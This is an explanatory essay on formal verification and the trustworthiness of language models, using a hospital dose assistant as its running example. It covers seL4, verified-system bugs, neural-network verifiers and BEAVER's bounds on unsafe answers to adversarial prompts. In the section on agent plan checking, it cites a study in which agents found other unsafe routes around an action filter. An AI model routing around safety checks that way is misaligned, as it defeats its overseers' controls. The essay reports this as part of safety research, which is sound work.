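# Can AI systems that cannot be formally verified be trusted with high-stakes information?

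## What does a proof of correctness establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical or exhaustive algorithmic reasoning to establish that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers apply it to processors, compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems, where a single fault can compromise all the software that depends on them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about medicines, court rulings and tax rules, and nobody has a comparable proof that their answers are correct.

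Systems that answer questions serve in an *informational role*, which means they output statements that people rely on to form beliefs or make decisions. An infusion pump that delivers ten times the right dose harms the patient directly, but a program that displays that dose does harm only if a nurse believes the figure and acts on it. The risk from such a program therefore depends partly on the reader's judgement.

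### A program that looks up a dose

Suppose a hospital keeps a table of 500 medicines, each with the maximum daily dose for an adult in milligrams. A short program takes a medicine's name, searches the table for it from the first row to the last, and returns the dose from the matching row. If no row matches, it returns "not listed".

The precise statement of what such a program must do is its specification, for which engineers write Φ. Let P(m) stand for the program's output on the input m, D for the set of names in the table, and T(m) for the dose in the row for m. Then the specification is:

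Φ: for every string m, P(m) = T(m) if m ∈ D, and P(m) = "not listed" if m ∉ D.

A tester picks some inputs, runs the program and compares the results with the table. Suppose the programmer made a common mistake and the loop stops one row early. The program answers correctly for 499 medicines but returns "not listed" for the one in row 500. A tester who tries ten of the listed medicines at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the error. She could try all 500, but Φ also covers misspellings and medicines missing from the table, and she could not try all of the roughly 10⁴³ thirty-character strings that can be made from 26 letters and a space.

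A proof covers all of these strings without running the program on any of them. It needs a mathematical model of the program, here a description of the loop and of what "compare" and "return" do. It relies on an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that if the loop is still going after i rows, none of the first i names equals m. This holds at the start, when i is zero, and each failed comparison preserves it. For every possible string m, the loop ends in one of two ways. If it reaches a row whose name equals m, the program returns the dose in that row, which is T(m) provided that no name occurs twice in the table. If it passes all 500 rows, m is not in D, and the program returns "not listed".

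The argument fails for the faulty program because its loop ends after 499 rows, without checking row 500. The name in row 500 is a counterexample, an input on which the program violates Φ. Many verification tools search for counterexamples automatically and print them, which is a large part of their everyday use.

People make mistakes in long proofs, so they use machines to check them. A model checker automatically explores every state of a model, if the model is small enough. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks each step of an argument that somebody supplies. Either kind of checker is sound if everything it certifies is true, given the specification and models its users supplied. A sound checker may still fail to certify a correct program. A checker that tried only names of up to eight letters and then reported success for all names would be unsound.

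A proof establishes correctness only relative to the specification Φ, which matters a good deal in medicine. If a clerk typed 40,000 instead of 4,000 in the table's row for paracetamol, the program returns 40,000, Φ holds, and the proof is still valid, because Φ refers to the table and includes nothing about pharmacology. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need.

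### The same question in free text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It uses a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the answer. If x is the question and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

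Developers train the model by first adjusting its parameters on a very large body of text, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow in that text. They then adjust the parameters further so that the model tends to produce answers that human raters or automatic graders score well. What the training texts contained about paracetamol affects parameters that also shape answers about football and tax, and nobody enters the dose as a row in a table. Two runs on the same question can give different sentences. An operator can make the answer repeatable by always taking the most probable token, but the repeated answer may still be wrong.

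The running example from here on is a *dose assistant*, a language model that answers the same question as the lookup program, but in free text. A nurse who types "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" might read that most adults can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours, and that people with liver disease should take less. This is arguably a better answer than the number 4,000, but Φ does not apply to it as it stands, because the output is a sentence with conditions that the table lacks, and somebody has to decide whether "most adults" agrees with the row. A developer can add the right row from the table to the model's input before it answers, but the model still composes the sentence by sampling, so the two-case argument about the loop does not apply.

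### What proof has achieved: the seL4 kernel

The best-known large proof about working software concerns seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and a microkernel is one cut down to the minimum. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel comprised 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code.

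The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification sets out the effect of each system call, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is the implementation. The proof shows refinement: every step the C program can take corresponds to a step the executable specification allows, and every step of the executable specification corresponds to one the abstract specification allows. The C code can therefore behave only in ways that the abstract specification permits. The model lets user programs do anything with the memory they can reach, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a system call.

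The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to build, including a prototype, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest mostly into tools and libraries. The proof script ran to 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages by the estimate of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project. Ordinary methods, in this case student projects and a port to another processor, had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were minor slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

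The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, according to Andronick (2022) in *The seL4 Verification Journey*. In the configurations with the fullest coverage, they now also establish that one application cannot, without authorisation, alter another's data, block its access to resources or obtain its secrets, and that the compiled binary does what the C code does. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that no functional-correctness defect has been found in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. This is the project's own count, but outsiders have had a fair chance to contradict it, since the source code has been public since 2014 and the kernel has been in use for over a decade.

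According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume the correctness of a few hundred lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the management of caches and address translation. They also assume that devices that write to memory directly behave correctly and that the hardware works as the model describes. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, from which one program can sometimes infer another's secrets. The Foundation reports small defects in every class of unverified code, and its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible kernel crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release fixed further faults outside the scope of the proofs, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

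Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that "the proof does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects." They argue that a person is more likely to spot errors in the abstract specification than in the C code, because the specification is a third the size and uses simpler concepts.

The main practical objection to proving software correct has long been the effort it takes. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need for people to write the proofs by hand. That obstacle is shrinking fast. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to verify xv6, a 6,657-line Unix-like kernel that its programmers had not designed for proof. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof under close human direction, and Kaashoek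 and Zeldovich see no need to read them because Rocq checks every step. People can therefore rely on a proof that a language model helped write without trusting the model, but that does not show that they can trust what it tells a nurse.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to choose which theorem to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent much of their effort designing specifications. Their work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the published model of the RISC-V processor, the hardware description on which the proof relied. Their main theorem also restricts what may appear on the console but doesn't require anything to appear, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. The evidence that xv6 does respond comes from running it. Similarly, a dose program that never displayed a dose would meet the requirement that every dose it displays be correct.

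### Where verified systems fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of code review and testing.

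Eleven of these were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's developers had assumed that one read from the network would deliver a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. The routine for saving snapshots truncated the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code also exhausted the stack, a limited region of memory, when one copy fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for the memory it would use.

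Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the implementation did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the consistency property to include exactly-once execution, so two competent groups had expected different things from the same guarantee. In Chapar, a check in a client program repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail.

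The remaining three affected the verification tools. One of them made verification unsound. A build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early, missed the line reporting that the prover had crashed, and so passed every program, including programs that asserted something false. The part that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, though they had searched for them specifically. A one-year sample of reports on four unverified systems contained 555 bugs, 12 of them protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems do far more and have far more users, and three verified prototypes make a small sample. The contrast between the proved code and the code around it in the verified systems is better evidence, because the same people examined both. The researchers attribute this contrast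 to redundancy that code outside the proof lacks: a verified component can violate a proved property only if a bug in the code coincides with a bug in the specification or the verifier that hides it.

The lookup program, too, is part of a larger system. A web form may cut off a long name before the program receives it, or a screen may label milligrams as micrograms. Either fault can lead the nurse to read the wrong dose even though the program satisfies Φ.

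### Assurance and trust

*Assurance* is justified confidence, from any kind of evidence, that a system has a stated property. *Trust* is a person's readiness to rely on the system, whether or not evidence warrants it, and it has no effect on how often the system is right. A nurse may trust the dose assistant because it writes fluently and was right last week. A pharmacist may distrust the lookup program, unaware that it has a machine-checked proof.

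Even developers who have a proof of correctness rely on other evidence too. The developers of seL4 run hundreds of tests for every change to the code and review the unproved parts by hand. Some of the tests run verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended, which a proof against that specification cannot show. Certification standards for critical software allow a mix of evidence for similar reasons. A hospital that installs the dose assistant has only these other kinds of evidence. It needs them to support the claim that a free-text answer is true, and nobody has yet written a specification Φ for that claim.

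## What did Seshia and colleagues ask for, and what can a language model not supply?

Engineers working on self-driving cars encountered the missing Φ before hospitals did. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) examined what it would take to formally verify systems that contain machine learning. They wrote the first version for a 2016 workshop, revised it until 2020, and published a version for a wider computing audience in 2022.

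In the abstract of their 2017 text, Seshia and colleagues describe verified AI as the goal of designing systems that are "provably correct with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". They ask for "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" in the 2020 abstract, but this softer wording was already in the 2017 introduction, where they also doubted that anyone could build a provably correct self-driving car. In the 2022 version, they add that formal methods are only one approach to trustworthy AI. Their paper therefore does not support the view that people should never rely on a system without a proof.

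### Three inputs and five challenges

A verifier takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment (everything outside the system that affects it), and the property Φ. It reports whether S satisfies Φ in E, usually with a counterexample if it doesn't. For the hospital's lookup program, S was the description of the loop, E allowed any string to arrive, and Φ was the two-case formula. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" more loosely than engineers who mean proof, and include simulations that search for violations of a formal property but cannot show that there are none.

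Their five challenges come from the difficulty of supplying these inputs for a learned system and of computing with them.

*Modelling the environment.* A device driver has a well-defined interface with the rest of the computer, so engineers can let E do anything that the interface permits. Nobody can list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. If the model lets other drivers do anything, one of them can always cause a crash, and the verifier reports failures that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues propose learning models of traffic and drivers from data. They also propose working out assumptions about E that are sufficient to guarantee Φ, and having the car monitor whether those assumptions hold while it drives.

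A learned component that detects pedestrians is hard to specify because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Seshia and colleagues advise specifying what the whole system should do and leaving the learned component without an exact specification of its own.

*Modelling the system.* Neural networks have a very large number of parameters, and some keep changing after release. Seshia and colleagues propose abstraction, which means replacing the network with a simpler model that preserves what matters for the property Φ. Explanations of the network's outputs can help with this.

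No algorithm can settle every verification question about systems that combine software with physical motion, even in principle. Seshia and colleagues recommend randomised tests that obey formal constraints, and searches for violations guided by a measure of how close each run comes to one.

*Designing for correctness.* Ideally a developer would build the network to satisfy Φ from the start by pairing the learning algorithm with a checker that returns counterexamples to learn from. If that fails, a simple verified backup can take over from the learned component when a monitor detects a problem.

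### The automatic brake

The main worked example in this research is an automatic emergency brake. A camera films the road, a neural network decides whether the picture contains a vehicle, and a controller brakes if necessary. Specifying the network on its own would mean defining which of the possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels show a vehicle. If anyone could write that definition, a programmer could turn it into code instead of training a network.

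The researchers therefore specify the car. If dist(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t, and δ is the minimum that the designers will accept, the property is:

Φ: dist(t) > δ at every time t from 0 to τ.

The formula does not refer to pictures or networks. In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) also converts it into a number, the smallest value of dist(t) − δ during the run, so that a program can search towards runs with the smallest margin.

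Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, show how to derive a requirement on the network from this property. They simulate a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away, and set δ to zero so that Φ forbids only a collision. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres, and beyond that the car depends on the camera.

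Dreossi and colleagues analyse the car first with an imaginary classifier that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. Let U⁺ be the set of starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe with the first classifier, and U⁻ the set from which it stays safe with the second. Outside U⁺, the car crashes even with the perfect classifier. Inside U⁻, the radar prevents a crash even if the camera detects nothing. The network makes a difference only for starting conditions in U⁺ but not in U⁻, written U⁺ \ U⁻, which they call the region of uncertainty. They therefore require the network to recognise the other vehicle in pictures from that region.

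They searched for violations by varying the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the scene, rather than altering individual pixels. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, missed a vehicle in the middle of a dark road, and the simulated car, which started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, hit it. When the car started 50 metres away at 28 miles per hour, missing a vehicle did not cause a collision. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than five metres away, but this made no difference because the brake does not use the camera at that range. Counting the classifier's errors would not have distinguished the one that caused a collision from those that did not.

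Dreossi and colleagues searched for failures, and they state that for systems of this kind "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". A proof would need a verifier for the two simplified systems and a way to cover the whole region of uncertainty.

A proof would also be only as good as the simulator. Seshia reports a trial in which a self-driving car turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road. His team ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2 per cent violated the safety property, and repeated seven selected cases on a test track. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe on the track 93.5 per cent of the time, and those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track 62.5 per cent of the time. The first figure matters more for a proof, because about one run in fifteen was unsafe when the model of E had predicted safety.

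The simulator draws each picture from a scene that it stores as data, so the researchers also know whether a vehicle is there. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) use this to define the correct output for every scene the simulator could generate. This gives them a specification for the perception network itself, valid within the simulator's world.

### S: the model

The developer of the dose assistant has an exact S, because the parameters and the sequence of arithmetic are on file. No one can describe the friction of a tyre that exactly. A hospital that rents the model over the internet may have neither the parameters nor the sequence of arithmetic, and the provider may replace the model with a newer one that an earlier analysis doesn't cover.

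Even with everything on file, the model is too large to analyse in full. The networks in the braking research had up to 60 million parameters, and a large language model can have a thousand times as many or more. Random sampling at each token adds to the difficulty, because even a 100-token answer can take an enormous number of paths. Singh (2026), in *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, disputes the common belief that formal methods cannot be applied to such models, but he certifies properties such as a low risk of catastrophic conversations, not the truth of an answer.

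The number of possible inputs is a less serious obstacle than it seems. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible questions of 1,000 tokens, but the camera in the braking example can in principle produce far more pictures, a number with over four million digits. Dreossi and colleagues could work with them because they needed only three numbers to describe the scenes they wanted to test. A developer could similarly generate questions for the dose assistant from a template with slots for the medicine, the patient's age and the state of the liver. The results would cover only questions that fit the template, and not one in which a nurse misspells a brand name, asks about two medicines at once and mentions the patient's drinking in passing.

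### E: questions and readers

For the dose assistant, E contains every question it might receive and every person who might read the answer. The questions alone need not be a problem, since the lookup program's Φ defined the right output for any string.

If the model of E allows a reader to do anything, it includes one who reads "4 grams" and gives 40, so no answer is safe. Similarly, a model that allows drivers to do anything always includes one who causes a crash. For drivers, Seshia and colleagues suggest learning a model of human behaviour from data, with guarantees about how accurate its predictions are, but nobody has such a model of how people read medical advice.

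Their other suggestion, monitoring assumptions while the system runs, works in part. Software can check that a question names exactly one medicine in the table, but not that the nurse has mentioned everything relevant. For example, a question about "an adult" looks the same whether or not the adult has liver disease.

### Φ: the missing distance

Distance makes a good specification because an instrument can measure it and its meaning does not depend on the network. No such quantity captures whether the dose assistant's output is true, so a verifier has nothing to check. Seshia and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that a learned component may be impossible to specify if its task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse as a person would. The 2022 version of their paper lists natural language processing among the tasks that are hard to formalise.

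You can specify some properties of a network without an outside measure of whether its answers are correct. Seshia's slides on specification list several, including robustness, monotonicity and fairness. Robustness means, roughly, that small changes to the input do not change the output. A model can be robust in this sense and still give dangerous advice, as it would if it recommended 40 grams of paracetamol, a potentially fatal overdose, to everyone.

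A bolder idea is to train the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network in place of the definition that nobody can write. For a car, the property might be that whenever the second network recognises a stop sign, the first one slows down. Regulators might supply such networks as references. For the dose assistant, the equivalent would be another language model that checks whether an answer agrees with the table. This second model, the judge, is an oracle, a procedure that labels outputs acceptable or unacceptable in place of a specification. A proof would then establish that the judge accepts every answer, and a false answer that the judge accepts would satisfy Φ. The arrangement is useful if the judge is much more reliable than the model it checks, but somebody still needs evidence that it is.

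### Does the end-to-end approach transfer?

The hospital can try what the car designers did and specify the whole ward instead of the text. Suppose nurses enter every dose into ordering software, and the requirement is that no order for medicine m exceeds T(m), the maximum in the table. Even with a perfect assistant, some orders could be too high, because nurses misread and mistype. But the software can refuse any dose above T(m), a check that corresponds to the car's radar. The requirement then holds whether the assistant is perfect or always wrong, so the region of uncertainty is empty. The hospital can prove the property by verifying a comparison between two numbers, without analysing the language model.

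This is a gain hospitals should want, but the requirement is weak. An order for the wrong medicine would satisfy it, as would an order for 4 grams a day in a patient whose liver cannot cope with that much. So would an order for a tenth of the effective dose, and a nurse may not notice that the dose is too low.

To rule out such cases, Φ would have to require the right dose for each patient, which is much harder to define than the car's requirement. By specifying what the vehicle must do instead of what the network must do, the car designers replaced an undefined notion, "this picture shows a vehicle", with a defined one, distance. If the hospital specifies the order instead of the text, it only replaces "this answer is true" with "this dose is right for this patient", which is no easier to define. A complete definition would contain the medical knowledge that the hospital bought the assistant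 to provide.

The hospital could instead specify a result further downstream that an instrument can measure, such as the level of paracetamol in the patient's blood. Φ would then be precise again, but E would have to include the staff on the ward and the patient's metabolism. Many informational roles don't have even this option. When someone asks a chatbot what a court decided, the result is a belief, and no instrument measures whether it is true. There is also no equivalent of the radar, so if the reader has no other source, every question lies in the region of uncertainty.

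Language models can still be tested end to end, and one large experiment shows why this is worth doing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. When three language models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did worse than a control group who used their usual methods, mostly internet searches.

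In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people then failed to include it in their answer. The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are old by now. Newer models may ask better questions, but that would not necessarily help with the larger part of the drop, which came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

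Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with the real results. A proof that includes the reader would need a simulated reader in E, and the ones in this study would have made the system look safer than it was.

### Where a proof is within reach

The end-to-end approach works best when a language model takes actions and people can state in advance which sequences of actions are acceptable. *Soteria* (2026) describes a framework for agents, which are programs that use a language model to call software tools and carry out a task. The model writes a plan as a set of states, with conditions on each step from one state to the next. A theorem prover checks the plan against formal policies before the agent calls any tools, and a monitor blocks forbidden steps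 while the plan runs. In the evaluation, no run violated a specification, whichever language model wrote the plans, and task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

People still have to supply the policies in formal language. In *Soteria*, a language model drafts them and a person validates them. If a policy is mistranslated, a plan can pass every check and still break the intended rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of such systems and identified translation into formal language as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. The proof also assumes that each tool behaves as described.

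Checking actions one at a time can also fail to make the whole task safe. In one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a filter blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The higher success rates in *Soteria* suggest that checking the whole plan in advance helps. Both results warrant only modest confidence, since Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade of certainty.

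A hospital could use this kind of check to guarantee that the dose assistant always retrieves the patient's recorded allergies and the table's row for the named medicine before it replies, because a policy can require actions to happen in a set order. A policy that the reply be true would need the specification Φ, which nobody has written. The hospital could instead let the model choose only the row, and have ordinary code display the medicine's name and dose exactly as the table gives them. The model could still choose the wrong row, but the nurse would see which medicine the dose is for. She would lose the advice about liver disease unless somebody had put it in the table.

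## What can be proved about a language model today?

Contrary to a common view, researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, including language models. They have held an annual contest in proving such properties since 2020, and they can now compute guaranteed limits on how likely a language model with billions of parameters is to give an unacceptable answer to a particular prompt. These proofs don't need a definition of truth because they use a narrower Φ, which requires only that a network's output stay the same or that another program accept it.

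### Proofs about small networks

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample. The most familiar condition is local robustness. For a picture that the network labels "truck", the verifier tries to prove that the label stays "truck" if each colour value in the picture changes by at most a small amount ε. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, so there are far too many variants to test one by one.

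Many verifiers therefore use bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single pictures. For example, a tiny network might take one input x between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is the margin m = 1.5 − a − b, the score of the right label minus the score of its rival, so the label is stable as long as m stays above zero.

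The simplest method keeps a separate range for each quantity. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so m lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the verifier cannot rule out a change of label. The range is too wide because the method allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

A better method tracks how each quantity depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels out, so a + b is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 for every allowed x, so the label cannot change.

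In a large network, the lines fit less closely with each layer, and the computed margin can fall below zero even when no input changes the label. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound, which splits the problem, for instance into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, bounds each part separately, and splits again wherever the result is still unclear. The number of parts can double with each round, so large networks are hard to verify.

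*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that 13 such tools competed on 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It also came first of seven ranked tools a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

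The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The benchmark dates from 2022, and the contest has not added a larger network since, despite four years of progress in the tools. VGG-16's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved the problems.

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than the older kind of network in VGG-16. The contest's benchmark for image-classifying transformers has two networks, of 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGG-16 and about a million times the size of these transformers. The contest also includes a sentence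 classifier, but it has only 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input, so a separate system must first turn the sentence into those numbers.

The verifiers are ordinary programs and may contain errors. The competition organisers give 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and one benchmark tests whether tools are sound. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds based on samples of the network's outputs, and its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound. The developers of the runner-up, vibecheck, built it over two months with an AI coding assistant.

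Another problem is that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round at every step. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore count as a counterexample on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such cases in 2026 but acknowledge that no rule removes the problem.

### Bounding the answers to one prompt

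Even a robustness proof would not show that the dose assistant's answers are right. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) addresses a question closer to what a hospital needs to know, which is how probable it is that the model's answer to a given prompt is acceptable. It examines all the possible outputs for one input, rather than one output for each of many inputs.

The BEAVER program runs the model and reads off the probability of each possible next token, without analysing the arithmetic inside the network. A larger model makes each run take more computation but does not make the proof more complicated, so the method works on models far too large for bound propagation.

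An oracle stands in for Φ and checks complete answers. It can be a search for forbidden words, a code analyser or another neural network, as long as it always returns the same result for the same text.

BEAVER records its search in a *token trie*, a tree whose root is the empty answer. Each branch adds one token, and each node stores the probability that the model's answer begins with the tokens on the path to it. The ends of the branches explored so far form the *frontier*. Some are complete answers that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved.

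At every step the program picks the most probable unresolved node. If the node is an unfinished answer, the program runs the model once to get all possible next tokens and adds them to the tree. If the node is a complete answer, the program passes it to the oracle. The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is the total probability of the accepted answers. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected answers.

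Suppose the hospital asks the dose assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, as a number and a unit only. The oracle accepts an answer if it matches the table, which gives 4,000 milligrams. With invented probabilities, and no unlisted token above 0.05, the search might go as follows:

| Step | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the model on the empty answer: "4" has probability 0.70, "3" has 0.10, all other tokens share 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
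| 2 | Run it on "4": "4 g" has 0.65, other continuations share 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Run it on "4 g": the answer ends there with probability 0.62 and continues with 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | The oracle accepts "4 g" | 0.62 | 1 |
| 5 | Run it on "3": "3 g" has 0.09, other continuations share 0.01 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 6 | Run it on "3 g": the answer ends there with probability 0.08 and continues with 0.01 | 0.62 | 1 |
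| 7 | The oracle rejects "3 g" | 0.62 | 0.92 |

After five runs of the model, the program has confirmed that answers with a total probability of 0.62 are acceptable and answers with a total probability of 0.08 are violations. The remaining 0.30 is unresolved, so the true probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.62 and 0.92. If the hospital requires 0.95, the program certifies the prompt as risky, because the probability cannot exceed 0.92. If the hospital requires 0.90, the prompt stays undecided and the search has to continue. A requirement of 0.60 would already be met.

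The proof that the bounds are sound is short. The probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. When the program extends an unfinished answer, it divides that answer's probability among the continuations, which changes neither bound. When the oracle classifies a complete answer, either the lower bound rises or the upper bound falls by that answer's probability. The program can therefore stop at any time and still report a correct interval.

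In practice the user sets a tolerance, and the program stops when no unresolved node has a probability above it or when it has used up its budget of runs. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that always picking the most probable node reaches any given tolerance in the fewest runs. An answer can never be more probable than its beginning, so any method must extend every unfinished answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and this method extends only those.

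### Results on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

In the revised version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues test five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on three tasks. The models are two from the Qwen3 series, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, and they range from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the first task, the model must not disclose any of 3,294 email addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. In the second, it must complete a C or C++ program without writing code that matches any of a list of insecure patterns. In the third, it must continue a provocative text without producing anything that the classifier Detoxify scores as toxic.

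Each task has 300 prompts, all containing instructions designed to make the model misbehave. A prompt counts as safe if acceptable answers get at least 0.9 of the probability, and as risky otherwise. The table gives the lowest and highest counts among the five models.

| Task | Longest answer | Certified risky (of 300) | Certified safe (of 300) | Undecided (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 145–162 | 86–151 | 0–52 |
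| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 97–155 | 19–59 | 120–161 |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 54–281 | 0–142 | 18–133 |

Across all five models, the program left undecided 6 per cent of the prompts about email addresses, 21 per cent of those about toxic text and 46 per cent of those about code. The email prompts were easiest because the models put most of their probability on a few short answers, and the program needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt. The other two tasks took about two minutes per prompt.

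The researchers compared this with a simpler verifier that draws whole answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, their method certified that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky, with less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. The simple verifier wastes effort by repeatedly drawing the same answers.

These proofs about models of a useful size refute the claim that no such proofs are possible. But proving that a model is risky this way is much easier than proving that it is safe. The program can certify a prompt as risky at the 0.9 threshold once it finds rejected answers with a total probability of just over 0.1. To certify the prompt as safe, it has to find accepted answers that add up to 0.9, and that probability is often spread over many wordings of harmless answers.

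One experiment tested the program on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, one of these models had decided in its reasoning to refuse a toxic request, but the program could certify only one of the 301 answers that followed as safe. The model could phrase its refusal in so many ways that hardly any wording was probable enough for the program to examine. A correct answer about paracetamol can also be worded in many ways, so the program would probably have the same problem with the dose assistant's full-sentence replies.

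The threshold of 0.9 is also low for medicine, since a "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable answer one time in ten. If a hospital wanted 0.999, the program would have to resolve all but 0.001 of the probability. To save time, the program discards very improbable tokens and counts them as unresolved. These tokens alone averaged 0.0015 of the probability for email addresses, 0.018 for toxic text and 0.024 for code. The hospital could discard less and search for longer, but for Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs and only reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300.

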